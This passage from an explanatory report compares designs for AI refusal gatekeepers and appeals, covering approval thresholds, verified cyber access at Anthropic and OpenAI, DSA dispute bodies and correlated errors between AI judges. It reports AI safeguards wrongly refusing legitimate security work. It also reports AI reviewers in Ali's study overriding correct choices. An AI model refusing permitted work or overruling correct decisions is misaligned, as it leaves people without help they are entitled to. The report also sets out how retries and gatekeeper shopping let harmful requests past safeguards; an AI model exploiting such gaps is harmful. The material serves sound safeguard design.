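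Requiring two approvals out of three approves fewer harmful requests and refuses fewer legitimate ones than the lenient gatekeeper alone, a shared middle verdict or random assignment without an appeal. Among 10,000 requests, 200 of them harmful, it would approve about 7 harmful requests and refuse about 103 legitimate ones. Requiring all three approvals would stop about 6 more harmful requests but refuse about 1,750 more legitimate ones, or roughly 270 extra wrong refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. That tradeoff is justified only when a single wrong approval would be very serious.

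### What an appeal adds

An appeal is a second try, so it can only increase the number of harmful approvals, but it is still worthwhile under random assignment. If everyone whose request fails appeals, the reviewer considers about 830 of every 10,000 requests, approves 588 legitimate ones and wrongly approves 3 or 4 harmful ones.

An appeal differs from gatekeeper shopping in three ways. The company names the reviewer in advance, so the requester can't look for a lenient one. The reviewer sees the refusal and the reason for it, and so can judge whether the first gatekeeper made a mistake. The requester gets only one appeal, and the reviewer's decision stands unless the facts change.

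An appeal also lets a company use a stricter first gatekeeper. The strict gatekeeper with an appeal would approve 6.9% of harmful requests and finally refuse 1.2% of legitimate ones. Both rates are lower than the lenient gatekeeper's without an appeal, but the reviewer would have to review about 1,370 cases instead of 830. An appeal is poorly suited to a design where all three gatekeepers must approve. It would raise harmful approvals from 0.1% to 2.1%, because one reviewer could then approve requests that the three gatekeepers together had stopped.

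The reviewer's powers also matter. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) had one AI model review another's choice among seven policy options. When the reviewer could replace any choice, both models tested replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with wrong ones. Ali then let a replacement take effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the original choice broke a binding rule and the replacement didn't. This design guarantees that correct choices are protected, and the reviewer still fixed as many rule violations as before. In a second set of tasks, however, the restriction also blocked many real improvements to choices that broke no rule.

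The tasks were artificial and the two models were fairly small, so the 85 is weak evidence of how often a human reviewer would wrongly overturn a refusal. But a company could easily copy the restriction by requiring its reviewer to name the rule that the first gatekeeper misapplied, or the fact it lacked, before reversing a refusal.

### When people can choose the appeal body

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a social media user who disagrees with a platform's moderation decision can appeal to an independent settlement body. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, users may choose any certified body that covers the subject and language. The platform therefore can't steer disputes towards a friendly body, but the user can pick one. According to *Article 21*, an unofficial commentary on the law, platforms needn't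 reopen a dispute that a body has already resolved, which limits resubmission but not the user's first choice of body.

The bodies' results differ. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a German body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Ireland, sided with users in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. Platforms often failed to send User Rights the disputed content, and it then decided for the user almost automatically, which may explain most of the gap without any difference in leniency. When User Rights did a full legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment 72.1% of the time. The remaining difference could come from the bodies receiving different cases, and Eder and Russo themselves work for User Rights.

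The same figures show that an appeal can also fail because the reviewer lacks the record needed to judge the refusal, or because the decision doesn't bind the platform. Automatically ruling for the requester when the record is missing would be dangerous in an AI system, where a missing log entry would turn into an approval. Cases at User Rights ended in line with its recommendation nearly 90% of the time at TikTok but only about 13% of the time at Meta.

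### Who appeals

The 0.7% in the worked example holds only if everyone appeals. Real participation can be far lower. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals (about one for every 29 bans) and overturned 42,000 bans. If wrongly refused requesters in the example appealed at that rate, 6.5% of legitimate requests would stay refused, and the appeal route would have almost no effect.

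Banning an account differs from refusing a request, and many of the banned accounts may have belonged to spammers with no case to make. The low number of appeals therefore doesn't prove that honest users gave up. The success rate of appeals also doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The success rate rose from about 3% in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, to about 11%. The figures don't show whether this was because the bans became less accurate or because the reviews improved.

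A company can get more people to appeal by putting the appeal option in the refusal message and filling in the details from the record. It should also have people grade a sample of uncontested refusals to estimate how many legitimate requesters never appeal.

### Verified access at Anthropic and OpenAI

The large AI providers offer something close to an appeal for cybersecurity work. Professionals prove who they are and what they do, and the provider relaxes some of its filters for them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, because the skills that find and fix a flaw can also exploit it.

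Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, describes the process:

1. The applicant needs a paid plan or a billing account, and applies as an individual or for an organisation. Each organisation can submit one application.
2. An individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.
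3. The applicant describes the security work and accepts the terms. Organisations must also confirm that they have certain security controls. Those seeking access for offensive testing need further evidence, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report.
4. Anthropic replies by email. Its target is two days for defensive work and two weeks for offensive testing, although high demand currently makes the second kind slower. There is no target for the highest tier, where Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government.
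5. An unsuccessful applicant can reapply after seven days.

Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data. Some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, stay prohibited at every tier.

Anthropic judges the applicant rather than the refused request, so this is not quite an appeal. Approved members can still have requests wrongly refused. In a September email to members, Anthropic (2026) linked to a form for reporting suspected false positives and said its team would review the specific block. That form is closer to the appeal in the worked example.

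OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has different requirements. According to OpenAI, individuals need a paid plan, a physical security key, extra account protection and an identity check. If the check fails, the support team can't override or explain the result. A researcher who posted *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* on OpenAI's forum had joined Anthropic's programme instantly, but was rejected by OpenAI even though the identity check had succeeded. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but mistakes will recur if nobody can correct them on appeal.

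Applicants disagree about whether the demands are reasonable. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), a security researcher describes how Claude Code interrupted his session although he wasn't planning anything offensive. He applied the same day, offering his blog and public profiles as evidence, and thought such capabilities shouldn't be open to everyone.

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes an engineer who took the other route. Claude Code found a security flaw in his own product, but its safeguards then stopped the repair. He objected to the wait, the data retention and handing over his passport or ID, so he used an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, to confirm and fix the flaw. Anthropic says everyday patching doesn't need the programme, so the original block may well have been a mistake.

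Identity checks probably deter harmful requesters more than legitimate ones, but they deter both. Suppose they stop all the harmful requesters in the example from appealing, and half the legitimate ones. Harmful approvals stay at 11.7%, and 3.7% of legitimate requests remain refused instead of 0.7%. A light appeal for the particular request, with identity checks only for broad and lasting exceptions, would deter fewer legitimate requesters.

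### If the gatekeepers share errors

The results for several gatekeepers depend on their errors being independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested that assumption with 174,384 verdicts from 28 language models, which judged factual claims, mathematical solutions and computer programs. They modelled each verdict as a hidden score with a cut-off and measured the correlation between the scores, which averaged about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families. This correlation is normally higher than the correlation between the yes-or-no verdicts.

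The next table applies Li and Hai's model to the three gatekeepers. Each cell gives harmful requests approved, then legitimate requests refused. Complete overlap means that all three gatekeepers approve any request the strict one approves, and all three refuse any request the lenient one refuses.

| Approvals needed | Independent | Hidden correlation 0.6 | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 31.6%; 0.01% | 25.2%; 0.7% | 20%; 2% |
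| Any two | 3.3%; 1.1% | 7.9%; 3.8% | 10%; 6% |
| All three | 0.1%; 18.9% | 1.9%; 15.5% | 5%; 12% |

Shared errors reduce the leak under free choice and increase it when all must approve, as in the earlier example with two gatekeepers. When all three must approve, the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 1.9%, so a company that multiplied the separate miss rates would expect about a twentieth of the actual leak. The rates for random assignment without a second try stay at 11.7% and 6.7% whatever the correlation, because only one gatekeeper decides each request. The middle column may overstate the effect of shared errors, because Li and Hai's models weren't deciding whether to refuse requests.

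Asking the same model again is much less useful than asking a different one. In Li and Hai's tests, repeated verdicts from the same model had an average hidden correlation of 0.84. At that level, three tries under the common rules would get about 16% of harmful requests approved, not 27.1%. That is still well above the 10% from a single shared verdict, so the company should save the verdict instead of relying on the model to repeat it.

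### If requesters get fewer or more tries

With independent errors and a free choice of gatekeeper that starts with the lenient one, one try lets through 20% of harmful requests and refuses 2% of legitimate ones. A second try, at the middle gatekeeper, changes these rates to 28% and 0.12%, and a third changes them to 31.6% and 0.01%. Among the same 10,000 requests, the second try approves 184 more legitimate requests and 16 more harmful ones. The third approves about 10 more legitimate requests and about 7 more harmful ones. Two tries therefore provide nearly all the benefit of allowing second opinions.

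The limit matters for appeals too, because ten independent appeals would raise harmful approvals under random assignment from 13.4% to 27.8%, close to the rate under free choice. The real increase should be smaller, since the same reviewers would probably spot many of the same problems again. Anthropic's seven-day wait slows repeat applications but doesn't cap them. A company can avoid most of the risk by requiring a new fact or new evidence for a second appeal.

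### Choosing a design

The choice of design should depend first on how serious each kind of error is. When Li and Hai used this to set the number of approvals needed, instead of always using a majority, the average loss on their scale fell from 60.25 to 52.50. Also allowing for correlated errors lowered it only a little further, to 50.77.

Volume matters because people can hear only so many appeals. At five minutes each, the 830 appeals in the example would take about 69 hours. Ownership determines which designs are possible because a company can't rewrite an outside provider's rules.

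| Harm from one wrong approval | Volume | Who controls the gatekeepers | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Low | One company | All must approve, and a refused request returns only with new facts |
| Severe | High | One company | One strict check on every route, with an appeal to a specialist |
| Severe | Any | Several companies | The company's own strict check in front of every provider, and verified access for staff whose work needs it |
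| Moderate, from an agent's actions | High | One company | A fixed gatekeeper for each type of action, refusals recorded by effect, and one appeal |
| Moderate, from text answers | High | Several companies | The best-tested provider for each sensitive subject, or a random draw if none is clearly better, and one appeal |
| Slight | High | Any | Free choice with at most two tries, and regular checks of the reversals |

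Most companies will need several rows. At the fictional Penmarrow Assays, deleting the production database belongs in the first row, dangerous protocols in the third, customer records in the fourth and questions about holiday rotas in the last.
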